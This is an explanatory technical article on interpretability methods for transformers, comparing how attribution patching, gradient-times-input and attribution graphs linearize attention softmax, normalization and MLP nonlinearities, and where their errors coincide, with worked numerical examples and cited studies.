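# Errors shared by attribution patching, gradient attribution and attribution graphs

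## Transformers, interventions and linear estimates

Attribution methods for language models estimate how much each internal part of a model, or each word of its input, contributes to a particular output. They belong mostly to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Three of these methods are widely used. Gradient attribution scores an input or an internal activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it, usually multiplied by its value or by a change in that value. Attribution patching uses the same derivative to predict how the output would change if one activation were replaced with its value on a different prompt. An attribution graph represents the computation on one prompt as a network of linear effects between the units of a simplified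 substitute for the model.

Attribution patching, gradient attribution and attribution graphs each replace a nonlinear calculation with a linear one built around a single input. Linear calculations take little compute, and their parts can be added together. But they are inaccurate where the model is nonlinear, and methods that linearize the same nonlinearity may share errors. To see where this could happen, readers need to know something about the model's components.

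### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the relevant experiments, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Addition is linear, so everything nonlinear happens inside the layers.

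A layer has two halves, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with a normalization step in front of each. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives the usual arrangement, where h is the residual stream entering the layer:

a = Attention(Norm(h))  
ĥ = h + a  
m = MLP(Norm(ĥ))  
h_next = ĥ + m

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. The unembedding is linear and produces one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

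Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, twelve in each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. At every position a head multiplies the normalized stream by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, and these multiplications are linear. The score s_ij, which governs how much position i takes from an earlier position j, is the dot product of q_i and k_j, up to a fixed constant. That is already nonlinear, because both factors depend on the input: double the query and the key, and the score quadruples. A softmax then converts the scores at position i into positive weights that sum to one:

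A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The weights A_ij make up the attention pattern. The head sums the values using these weights, Σ_j A_ij v_j, and a final matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. If the pattern were constant, this stage would be linear in the values. Elhage and colleagues rely on this split between pattern and values to analyse which positions a head draws on separately from what it copies. However, the pattern is not constant, because it is computed from the same residual stream as the values.

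Normalization keeps the vectors at a steady scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which has replaced it in most newer models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Subtracting the mean is linear, and so is the learned rescaling that usually follows the division. The division itself is nonlinear because its denominator depends on every entry of the vector. Doubling the whole vector leaves the output almost unchanged, whereas a linear function would double it. Elhage and colleagues absorb LayerNorm into the neighbouring matrices "up to a variable scaling", which is valid algebra, but later treating that scaling as fixed introduces error.

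The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are the neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. The matrix multiplications are linear, but the activation function isn't. ReLU, the simplest one, returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. Elhage and colleagues could treat attention as linear by holding the attention pattern fixed, but they couldn't do the same for MLPs because of the GELU. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by replacing the MLPs with a transcoder, a sparse substitute trained to imitate them. Researchers hope to interpret the transcoder's active units, which are called features.

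### Measuring an effect by intervening

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made this indirect-object task a standard test case. Its main output metric, M, is a logit difference, which for this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's average M was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

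Which components produce that preference? Activation patching tries to find out by experiment. It needs a second prompt that differs in one detail, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the first prompt and record M.
3. Run it on the first prompt again, but overwrite one activation (the output of one attention head at the last position, say) with the saved value. Let everything downstream recompute, and record M again.

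The change in M between the last two runs is that component's reference effect, which researchers can use to judge estimates that take less compute. The difference between the component's two activations is the patch, δ. In an invented example, M falls from 3.5 to 2.0, so the effect is −1.5, and the head evidently carries some information about who did the giving. Features that the two prompts share, such as being in English or needing a name next, mostly cancel out.

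In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda ran this on the residual stream with a nearly identical pair of sentences, copying activations in the opposite direction. The decisive information was at the second mention of the subject in the early layers and moved to the final position around layers 7 and 8. This is consistent with the circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found in the same model. In that circuit, "S-Inhibition" heads in those two layers make later "Name Mover" heads attend less to the repeated name, and the Name Movers copy the other name.

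Activation patching is itself an imperfect reference, and an estimate that matched it perfectly would inherit its problems. Its result depends on the contrasting prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that swapping the giver picks out components that track which name is the indirect object and its position, while replacing every name brings in the rest of the mechanism. The result also depends on the direction of patching. If the output needs two components at once, breaking either one shows an effect, but restoring either one in an otherwise broken run shows nothing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that corrupting a prompt with random noise and corrupting it with a swapped name flagged different sets of heads, and that a probability metric can overlook components that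 push against the right answer. Even with swapped names and logit differences, their cutoff caught only one of the three Name Movers. Other components can also hide an effect by compensating for the ones removed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers, which Heimersheim and Nanda put at about 0.7 of the lost effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed it for single heads across several model families, found it partial and very noisy, and attributed possibly 30% of it to the change in the final normalization denominator.

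### Replacing the experiment with a slope

Activation patching also takes a lot of compute, since every component needs its own run. The Mary and John prompt has 14 tokens, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 2,016 runs. Patching the model's 36,864 MLP neurons in the same way would take about 516,000 more. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a much larger Google DeepMind model. These counts are for one pair of prompts, and a serious analysis averages over many.

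Calculus offers a way out. Hold the prompt fixed and treat M as a function of the one activation a that the experimenter wants to replace. The first-order Taylor estimate is then

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M·δ

The gradient ∇M gives the rate at which M changes as each entry of a changes slightly. The predicted effect of the patch is ∇M·δ, the sum over entries of slope times distance. This is called a tangent estimate because it follows the straight line that touches the curve at the starting point. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients during training, gives ∇M for every activation in the model in a single backward pass. One pair of prompts therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda estimated that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold for patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

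The linear estimate relies on the patch being a small change, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this, even when the two prompts differ in only one detail. The estimate omits the Taylor terms that grow with the square and higher powers of δ, and it can be inaccurate even for a modest patch.

Saturation means that a function is nearly flat where the slope is measured, although a large change in input would change its output substantially. For example, the S-shaped sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), has a value of 0.9997 and a slope of 0.0003 at x = 8. Moving x down to 0 lowers the value to 0.5, a change of about −0.5, but the tangent at x = 8 gives an estimate of only −0.003.

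A threshold is a point at which a unit switches on or off, so its behaviour on one side does not predict its behaviour on the other. For example, ReLU has slope zero at x = −1. Increasing x by 3 raises the output from 0 to 2, but the tangent estimate stays at 0. From x = 1, decreasing x by 3 lowers the output by only 1, while the tangent estimate gives a fall of 3. A linear estimate can therefore miss an effect or overstate it, depending on which side of the threshold the calculation starts from.

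An interaction is a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. For the product a·b at a = 1 and b = 1, raising a to 2 adds 1 and raising b to 3 adds 2. Doing both adds 5, but the tangent estimate is 3. Attention multiplies attention weights by values, so products like this occur in every layer, and a patch to one early component can change both factors at once.

Even exact patching can miss interactions between two components when experiments change only one at a time, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. They tested one pair from the indirect-object circuit and found that changing an S-Inhibition head shifted the effect of the downstream Name Mover by a median of 2.62% of its usual magnitude. The small shift is reassuring for this one connection, but they call the result exploratory.

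### Why agreement can be cheap

People still use linear estimates, mainly as a filter. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by the estimate and then running activation patching on those at the top. This removes false positives but misses false negatives, the components with a large reference effect and an estimate near zero, because they rank too low to be checked. Approximations designed to be more accurate save less compute. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), integrated gradients, which averages the slope over many points between the two activations, takes roughly 25 GPU-days per task on models of 8 billion parameters or more.

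When two methods that take little compute agree, how reassuring that is depends on why each one fails. Suppose each misses one important component in ten. If their failures are independent, both will miss about one important component in a hundred. If the failures have the same cause, both could miss the same one in ten, and the second method would then find none of the components the first missed.

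Suppose a component in a transformer matters only because it changes where a later head attends. An attribution graph is a frozen estimate because it treats the attention pattern as constant, so it gives that route a score of exactly zero. A tangent estimate lets the pattern change, but if the softmax is saturated, the slope is close to zero and so is the score. The two estimates are calculated differently, but both would miss the component's importance because its effect passes through the attention pattern.

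More data from the same method doesn't necessarily help either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared attribution patching with exact patching and found that, on a single prompt, the errors of many components share one sign. The errors also recur for the same component from prompt to prompt, so averaging across prompts leaves much of the error. The averages could therefore look stable and still be wrong about the same heads. On a factual-completion task, a correction learned from exact measurements on a few separate prompts cut the error of the averaged scores by 75% to 79%.

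## The linear model behind each method

Many straight lines pass through a given point on a curve, and the three methods don't all use the same one. Take the product x·x at x = 3, where its value is 9. Differentiating it gives the tangent 6x − 9. Holding one factor constant at 3 gives 3x. A simple substitute trained in advance might be 4x − 4, which gives 8 at x = 3. Adding the missing 1 as a constant makes it 4x − 3.

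All of these lines give 9 at x = 3. At x = 4 the product is 16, and the lines give 15, 12 and 13. At x = 0 the product is 0, and the lines give −9, 0 and −3. The tangent is the most accurate line for the small move to x = 4 and the least accurate for the larger move to x = 0.

Gradient attribution and attribution patching approximate each nonlinear operation in the model by its tangent. An attribution graph holds attention patterns and normalization denominators constant and replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute.

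### Gradient times input

For an activation x and an output metric M, the score is

score(x) = x · ∇M

where the dot multiplies each entry of x by its own slope and adds up the results. This is the tangent estimate from attribution patching with a vector of zeros in place of the second prompt's activation. The patch is then δ = −x, the predicted change in M is −x·∇M, and the score is the predicted loss from deleting x. For the product x·x at x = 3, the score is 3 × 6 = 18, while deleting x really loses 9.

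Nanda applies the formula to attention weights, multiplying each weight by its gradient, and describes the result as a linear approximation to setting the weight to zero. This method needs no second prompt, so a researcher can run it on any text where a head does something interesting. But without a second prompt, the effects that two prompts would share don't cancel out. On the Mary and John sentence, a head that helps establish that a name comes next can score as highly as a head that picks the right name.

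Zero can also be an odd baseline. Attention weights at a position sum to one, so setting one to zero gives a pattern that the softmax could never produce. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline.

### Attribution patching for nodes and edges

Attribution patching replaces zero with a real activation from another prompt. There are still two places to measure the slope. Nanda copies activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted run, and takes the gradient on the corrupted run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, go the other way and take it on the clean run:

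restoring: (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M at the corrupted run  
breaking: (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∇M at the clean run

These formulas estimate the results of different experiments, and their estimates can differ greatly even where the experiments' results agree. In the sigmoid example, the tangent at x = 8 misses almost all of the 0.5 drop to x = 0. In the other direction, the tangent at x = 0 has a slope of 0.25, so it predicts a rise of 2, four times the actual rise. Nanda considers the overestimate the lesser problem, because following up with activation patching would expose it.

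Linearity makes the scores additive. The estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and a head's estimate is the sum of its estimates at each position. Estimates for heads in different layers don't add up this way, because the gradient at an early head includes the part of its effect that passes through later heads.

The same arithmetic works for connections. An edge runs from an upstream component u to a downstream component v that reads u's output from the residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, one can imagine changing u's contribution to what v reads while every other component reads the original. If u is the output in the run that receives the patch and u′ is the output on the other prompt, the estimate is

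score(u→v) = (u′ − u) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

The gradient here is taken with respect to v's own copy of the stream, so it covers only paths to the output that pass through v. The scores of all edges into v, including the one from the embedding, sum to the estimate for patching v's entire input. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, but each score is only a dot product.

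Syed and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for finding circuits, called edge attribution patching. They average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k. They also point out that the method fails completely with KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure how far a patch moves the model's output probabilities from their original values. Before any patch the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope is zero in every direction. Every edge then gets a score of zero, whatever its actual effect. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using task-specific metrics.

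### Transcoders

An attribution graph needs some preparation before anyone chooses a prompt. Researchers first train transcoders to imitate the model's MLPs. In the simplest version there is one for each layer, which takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output y:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)  
ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector (its row of W_enc) determines what it responds to, and its decoder vector (its column of W_dec) is what it adds to the residual stream. The function f is often ReLU or JumpReLU, which outputs zero up to a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training penalizes both inaccurate predictions and too much activity, so most features are inactive on any given token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features each for the open-weight Qwen-3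 models.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs in their current form, used cross-layer transcoders. There a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_ℓ′ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) z_ℓ′

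"Circuit Tracing" trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million features respectively. The largest transcoder for the research model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features.

Cross-layer features shorten the paths in graphs. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 edges, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a real part of the computation if the model itself builds up the signal over several layers, with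 Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other.

### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues swap every MLP for its transcoder and call the result a replacement model. Their best replacement model for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest prompts. The errors compound from layer to layer. The replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so they build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model.

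To build the model behind an attribution graph, researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. At each layer and position, they compute the transcoder's error, e = y − ŷ, and add it back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. Nothing else in the normalization step needs to be held constant. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds the same kind of model for the image generator FLUX.1, recomputes the mean each time because subtracting it is linear. The finished model has the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt, apart from floating-point error.

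The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output logits. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in a review by researchers from five organisations that error nodes prevent important circuits from being traced in many cases.

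### What an edge measures

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w is the derivative of the target's pre-activation, its value before f applies, with respect to a_s. For a per-layer transcoder, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the weight as

w(s→t) = (decoder of s)ᵀ · J · (encoder of t)

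A cross-layer feature has a term like this for each layer it writes to before the target, and the weight is the sum of these terms. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the residual stream at the target with respect to the residual stream at the source. Unlike an ordinary Jacobian, it has stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. A stop-gradient keeps a quantity's value but treats its derivative as zero.

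Because of the stop-gradients on MLP outputs, an edge in an attribution graph measures only direct influence. If s affects t through a third feature, the graph shows this as two edges in a row. Edge attribution patching instead uses a gradient that runs from v through everything downstream to the output. Its scores are in units of M, while a graph's edges into features are in units of the target's pre-activation, so the two kinds of edge weight aren't directly comparable. Edges into the output are easier to compare, because *circuit-tracer* (2025), an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues for making these graphs, can use a logit difference as the target.

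With MLPs out of the way, only two kinds of step remain between source and target. A signal can stay in the residual stream, which multiplies it by the identity matrix. Or it can pass through an attention head from one position to another, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and by the head's OV matrix, the combination of its value and output matrices. (The fixed normalization denominators only rescale these steps.) J is the sum over all possible paths p, with the steps π_i along each path multiplied together:

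J = Σ_p Π_i π_i

In an invented example, a source feature on the word "John" has activation 3, and the target is at the final position one layer later. One head gives "John" an attention weight of 0.8, and the source's decoder vector, after passing through that head's OV matrix, has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder vector. Another head gives "John" a weight of 0.1, with a dot product of 2. Then w = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6, and the edge is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The calculation treats the attention weight of 0.8 as a constant, so if the source feature is part of the reason the first head attends to "John", the 1.8 doesn't include that contribution.

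The number of paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer plus the residual stream, so two features separated by five attention layers are connected by over 371,000 paths, even before counting the positions each path can pass through. A single backward pass computes the sum of the paths' contributions without listing them. It starts from the target's encoder vector and gives a gradient at every earlier point. The dot product of that gradient with a source's output vector gives the edge from that source to the target. Hanna and Ameisen repeat this for each target, limiting the graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and report times from a few seconds to a minute or two per graph.

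The sum isn't broken down by head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break down the residual stream into features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, so each head's contribution can be calculated. However, the MLPs are no longer linear, and the edges through them are ordinary gradients.

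In the transcoder version, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from constant bias terms:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

This property is attractive because it accounts for all of a feature's input. Hanna and Ameisen call the edge values exact, "conditional on the model's attention patterns and layer normalization denominators". That condition matters a great deal when predicting what would happen on a different prompt, where the attention patterns and denominators would both change. *DifFRACT* states a further condition, claiming linear interactions only for a fixed set of active features, since a large enough change can switch features on or off.

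### From edges to influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues add up the strength of all the paths from each node to the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A now stands for this rescaled matrix, A² contains the strengths of all two-edge paths, A³ those of three-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix is the total:

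B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forwards through the model. A node's overall influence is its average influence on the output logits, weighted by each token's probability. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that make up 80% of the total influence, then the edges that make up 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same construction with thresholds of 80% and 95%.

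Influence is useful for ranking, but it doesn't predict the size of an intervention's effect. Suppose a token embedding contributes 4 to a feature and 1 directly to a logit, and the feature contributes −3 to the same logit. After rescaling, the edge from the embedding to the feature becomes 1, because the embedding is the feature's only input, and the two edges into the logit become 0.25 and 0.75. The embedding's influence on the logit is 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1, the maximum, but its signed contribution by both routes is 1 − 3 = −2. The influence score omits the sign of the contribution and the partial cancellation between the two routes.

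### Where the linear models differ

The table shows how each method treats each nonlinear part of a transformer. The attribution patching column covers nodes and edges, and the last column describes the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

| Nonlinearity | Gradient times input | Attribution patching | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention softmax | differentiated at one point | differentiated at one point | held constant |
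| Normalization denominator | differentiated at one point | differentiated at one point | held constant |
| MLP activation function | differentiated at one point | differentiated at one point | replaced by a trained substitute |
| Product of query and key | differentiated at one point | differentiated at one point | held constant |
| Product of attention weight and value | differentiated at one point | differentiated at one point | weight held constant, value free to vary |

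Many newer models also multiply two branches inside the MLP, and a transcoder replaces that product along with the activation function. Another softmax at the end of the model turns logits into probabilities. Gradient methods differentiate this softmax if the metric is a log-probability, as in the experiments in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, but attribution graphs stop at the logits.

It's tempting to say that all three methods freeze attention and normalization, since all three are linear. This is a mistake. A standard gradient includes the effect of a changing attention pattern. If a patch changes both the values v_j and the weights A_ij at position i, the tangent estimate of the change in a head's weighted sum is

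Σ_j A_ij Δv_j + Σ_j ΔA_ij v_j

with ΔA_ij itself estimated from the slope of the softmax. An attribution graph keeps the first sum and drops the second. Normalization works the same way. Dividing a vector x by its denominator r gives a tangent estimate of Δx/r − x·Δr/r², and the graph keeps only Δx/r.

By default, attribution patching differentiates through the LayerNorm denominators and attention patterns instead of holding them constant. Syed and colleagues get their gradients from one ordinary backward pass in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Nanda discusses freezing the denominators or the attention patterns as optional changes to the method, although his code for edges treats the LayerNorm scale as fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) attributes some of attribution patching's errors to vanishing derivatives in LayerNorm, which could not happen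 if the method held the denominator constant.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) presents relevance patching as a departure from attribution patching. The method replaces the usual gradients with coefficients from a different set of backward rules. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the forward pass stays the same, while the backward pass treats the normalization scale and the attention pattern as constants and uses a modified activation function. Relevance patching is closer to an attribution graph than to attribution patching in that it holds both the scale and the pattern constant.

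Some attribution graphs also do not use the linear model in the last column. The version by Kamath and colleagues is one exception. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) is another, and builds graphs of the differences between two models using features trained to capture only what changed. The edges in these graphs pass through the base model's own MLPs by relevance propagation, so they include indirect effects that an ordinary transcoder graph would show as separate steps.

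These differences affect the errors. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions with values 1 and 0, so its output is 0.5. A patch that raises the first position's score by 1 and leaves the values alone increases the output by 0.231, to 0.731. The tangent estimate of this increase is 0.25, which is slightly too high, and the frozen estimate is 0, which is too low. If the softmax were saturated, both estimates would miss the effect of a large patch. The errors therefore have opposite signs in the first case and the same sign in the second, even though the component and the methods are the same. The linearity of all three methods is not enough to show that they share an error, so each nonlinearity has to be checked separately.

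### Exact at one point

A local replacement model reproduces every activation by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. If a transcoder always output zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and adding them back would still reproduce the original activations perfectly, even though the graph would contain no features.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms, and they test this separately with perturbations. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison slightly overstates the local replacement model's accuracy near that point. A first-order Taylor approximation has the right value and slope there, so its error shrinks faster than the change does as the change gets smaller. Freezing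 a quantity preserves the value but generally not the slope. For example, freezing one factor of x·x at x = 3 gives the line 3x, which has a slope of 3 instead of 6 and so underestimates the effect of even a very small change by about half.

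## Attention: saturated softmax and fixed attention patterns

Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions with scores of 5 and 0. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.993. If a patch lowers the first score to −5, the weight drops to 0.007, a change of −0.987, and almost all of the attention moves to the second position. The slope at the starting point is 0.9933 × 0.0067, or about 0.0066 per unit of score, so the tangent estimate for a fall of 10 is only −0.066. An attribution graph also misses the shift, because it freezes the weight at 0.993 and so estimates a change of 0.

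Gradient attribution has the same problem. It multiplies the first position's key by its gradient to approximate the effect of setting the key to zero, which would lower the score to 0 and the weight to 0.5. The weight would change by −0.493, but the estimate is −0.033.

Swapping the two prompts doesn't help here, although it turned an underestimate into an overestimate in the earlier sigmoid example. The softmax is as flat at −5 as it is at 5, so the tangent estimate for the reverse patch is only +0.066. Integrated gradients would get this case right, because its path includes the steep part around 0.

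### Recomputing the softmax

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in Pythia, a family of open-weight language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component. They compared each component's rank under attribution patching with its rank under activation patching. One test prompted Pythia-12B for the country that Barcelona is in, with patches taken from a matching prompt about Beijing.

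Attribution patching gave low ranks to many components with large reference effects, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these queries and keys changed an attention weight a lot. We would expect this from saturation, because the gradient is least informative when a head is about to switch its attention from one position to another.

Their fix calculates the troublesome step exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a patched query or key, they work out the new attention weights A′ and then take

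estimate = Σ_j (A′_j − A_j) · ∂M/∂A_j

In the two-position example, the estimate now uses the true change in the first weight, −0.987, instead of −0.066. It still treats everything downstream of the attention weights as linear, so it can be wrong there, but this softmax no longer introduces an error.

Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. For queries, the correction needs one more attention calculation, which combines the queries from one prompt with the keys from the other. Keys are harder because each key affects the attention weights at every later position. Recomputing those softmaxes for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one score leaves the other positions' weights in the same proportions to each other, so a sigmoid gives the new weight on the patched position and the remaining weights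 scale by a common factor. This makes the time proportional to the square of the prompt length instead.

Kramár and colleagues call the reduction in false negatives major but give no miss rate. Their plots show ranks and the number of forward passes needed to find the most important components. On the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax rather than from their other change, which drops one layer at a time from the backward pass to expose effects that cancel. For attention components averaged over many prompt pairs, they recommend the softmax fix on its own.

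The fix corrects the scores of queries and keys, but the score of an earlier head or MLP neuron that influences them still depends on an ordinary gradient through the saturated softmax. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Movers attend. If a Name Mover's softmax were saturated, the fix could find the Name Mover's query and still miss the S-Inhibition head that controls it. Scoring edges would help, and Kramár and colleagues explain how to apply the same correction to edges that end in a query or key.

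### Several positions with the same information

The gradient can also vanish when no single weight is close to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Let s_j be the score of position j, A_j its attention weight, and g_j = ∂M/∂A_j the rate at which the output metric changes with that weight. Raising s_j increases A_j at a rate of A_j(1 − A_j) and decreases every other weight A_k at a rate of A_j A_k. By the chain rule,

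∂M/∂s_j = g_j A_j (1 − A_j) − Σ_{k≠j} g_k A_j A_k

The weights sum to one, so 1 − A_j is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

∂M/∂s_j = A_j Σ_{k≠j} A_k (g_j − g_k)

In the two-position example, the product A_j A_k is tiny, which is ordinary saturation. If the head instead attends to several positions with similar value vectors, the differences g_j − g_k between those positions are close to zero, because each g_k is the dot product of the value v_k with the gradient at the head's output. The sum also includes positions with different values, but their attention weights are very small. If none of those weights is larger than ε, the size of the gradient is at most ε A_j Σ |g_j − g_k|, where the sum runs over the positions with different values.

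Edin and colleagues illustrate this with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing either of the first two attention scores moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing both scores lowers the output to 0.

Attribution patching's tangent estimate roughly agrees with the reference effect when only one score changes, because activation patching on either key alone would also show almost no effect. An error appears when one patch changes several scores at once, as a patched query often does. With scores of 5, 5 and 0 and the same three values, lowering only the first score to −5 changes the output by −0.003. Lowering the first two scores to −5 changes it by −0.983, but the tangent estimate is −0.033 and the frozen estimate is again 0.

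The first two positions have the same value, so they affect the output like a single position with a weight of 0.997. The softmax is therefore saturated for the pair, though the head doesn't look saturated from its individual weights, the largest of which is just under 0.5.

Edin and colleagues measured how common this self-repair is in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on tasks such as fact checking, sentiment classification and reading comprehension. They considered only sets of attention weights that contained at least one of the top 1% of weights, ranked by A_j g_j. They counted a set as self-repair if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the g's at those positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

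These counts show that self-repair occurs, but they don't give its rate. Average prompt length ranged from 78 to 1,184 tokens, and longer prompts have more places for self-repair to occur. Even a model with only 144 heads, like GPT-2 small, would produce about 48,000 sets of attention weights on a 336-token prompt, the average length in one of the fact-checking datasets. The cutoffs are also somewhat arbitrary, and Edin and colleagues say they chose them only to get a countable set of cases to plot. In those cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. This also held with similarity cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.2.

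### A gradient at a higher temperature

The proposed remedy uses a less saturated softmax on the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. When the gradient reaches the attention weights, the method divides the scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the softmax and uses the flatter weights in the derivative. Dominant positions lose some weight and negligible ones gain some, so positions with different values contribute more to the sum Σ A_k (g_j − g_k) and the gradient no longer vanishes.

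The table compares the estimates on invented cases. In each case, the last position has value 0 and the others have value 1. The temperature column uses the flatter weights in the gradient formula above and omits the factor of one half from differentiating s/2.

| Scores before → after | True change in output | Tangent | Tangent at temperature 2 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 → −5, 0 | −0.987 | −0.066 | −0.701 | 0 |
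| 5, 0 → 4, 0 | −0.011 | −0.007 | −0.070 | 0 |
| 0, 0 → 5, 0 | +0.493 | +1.250 | +1.250 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 0 → −5, −5, 0 | −0.983 | −0.033 | −0.379 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 0 → −5, 5, 0 | −0.003 | −0.017 | −0.189 | 0 |

The higher temperature greatly improves the estimates for the two large switches of attention, but it makes the estimate about six times too large for the small change from 5 to 4, where the ordinary tangent had a smaller error. In the last row, it also gives a substantial score to a patch that does almost nothing on its own.

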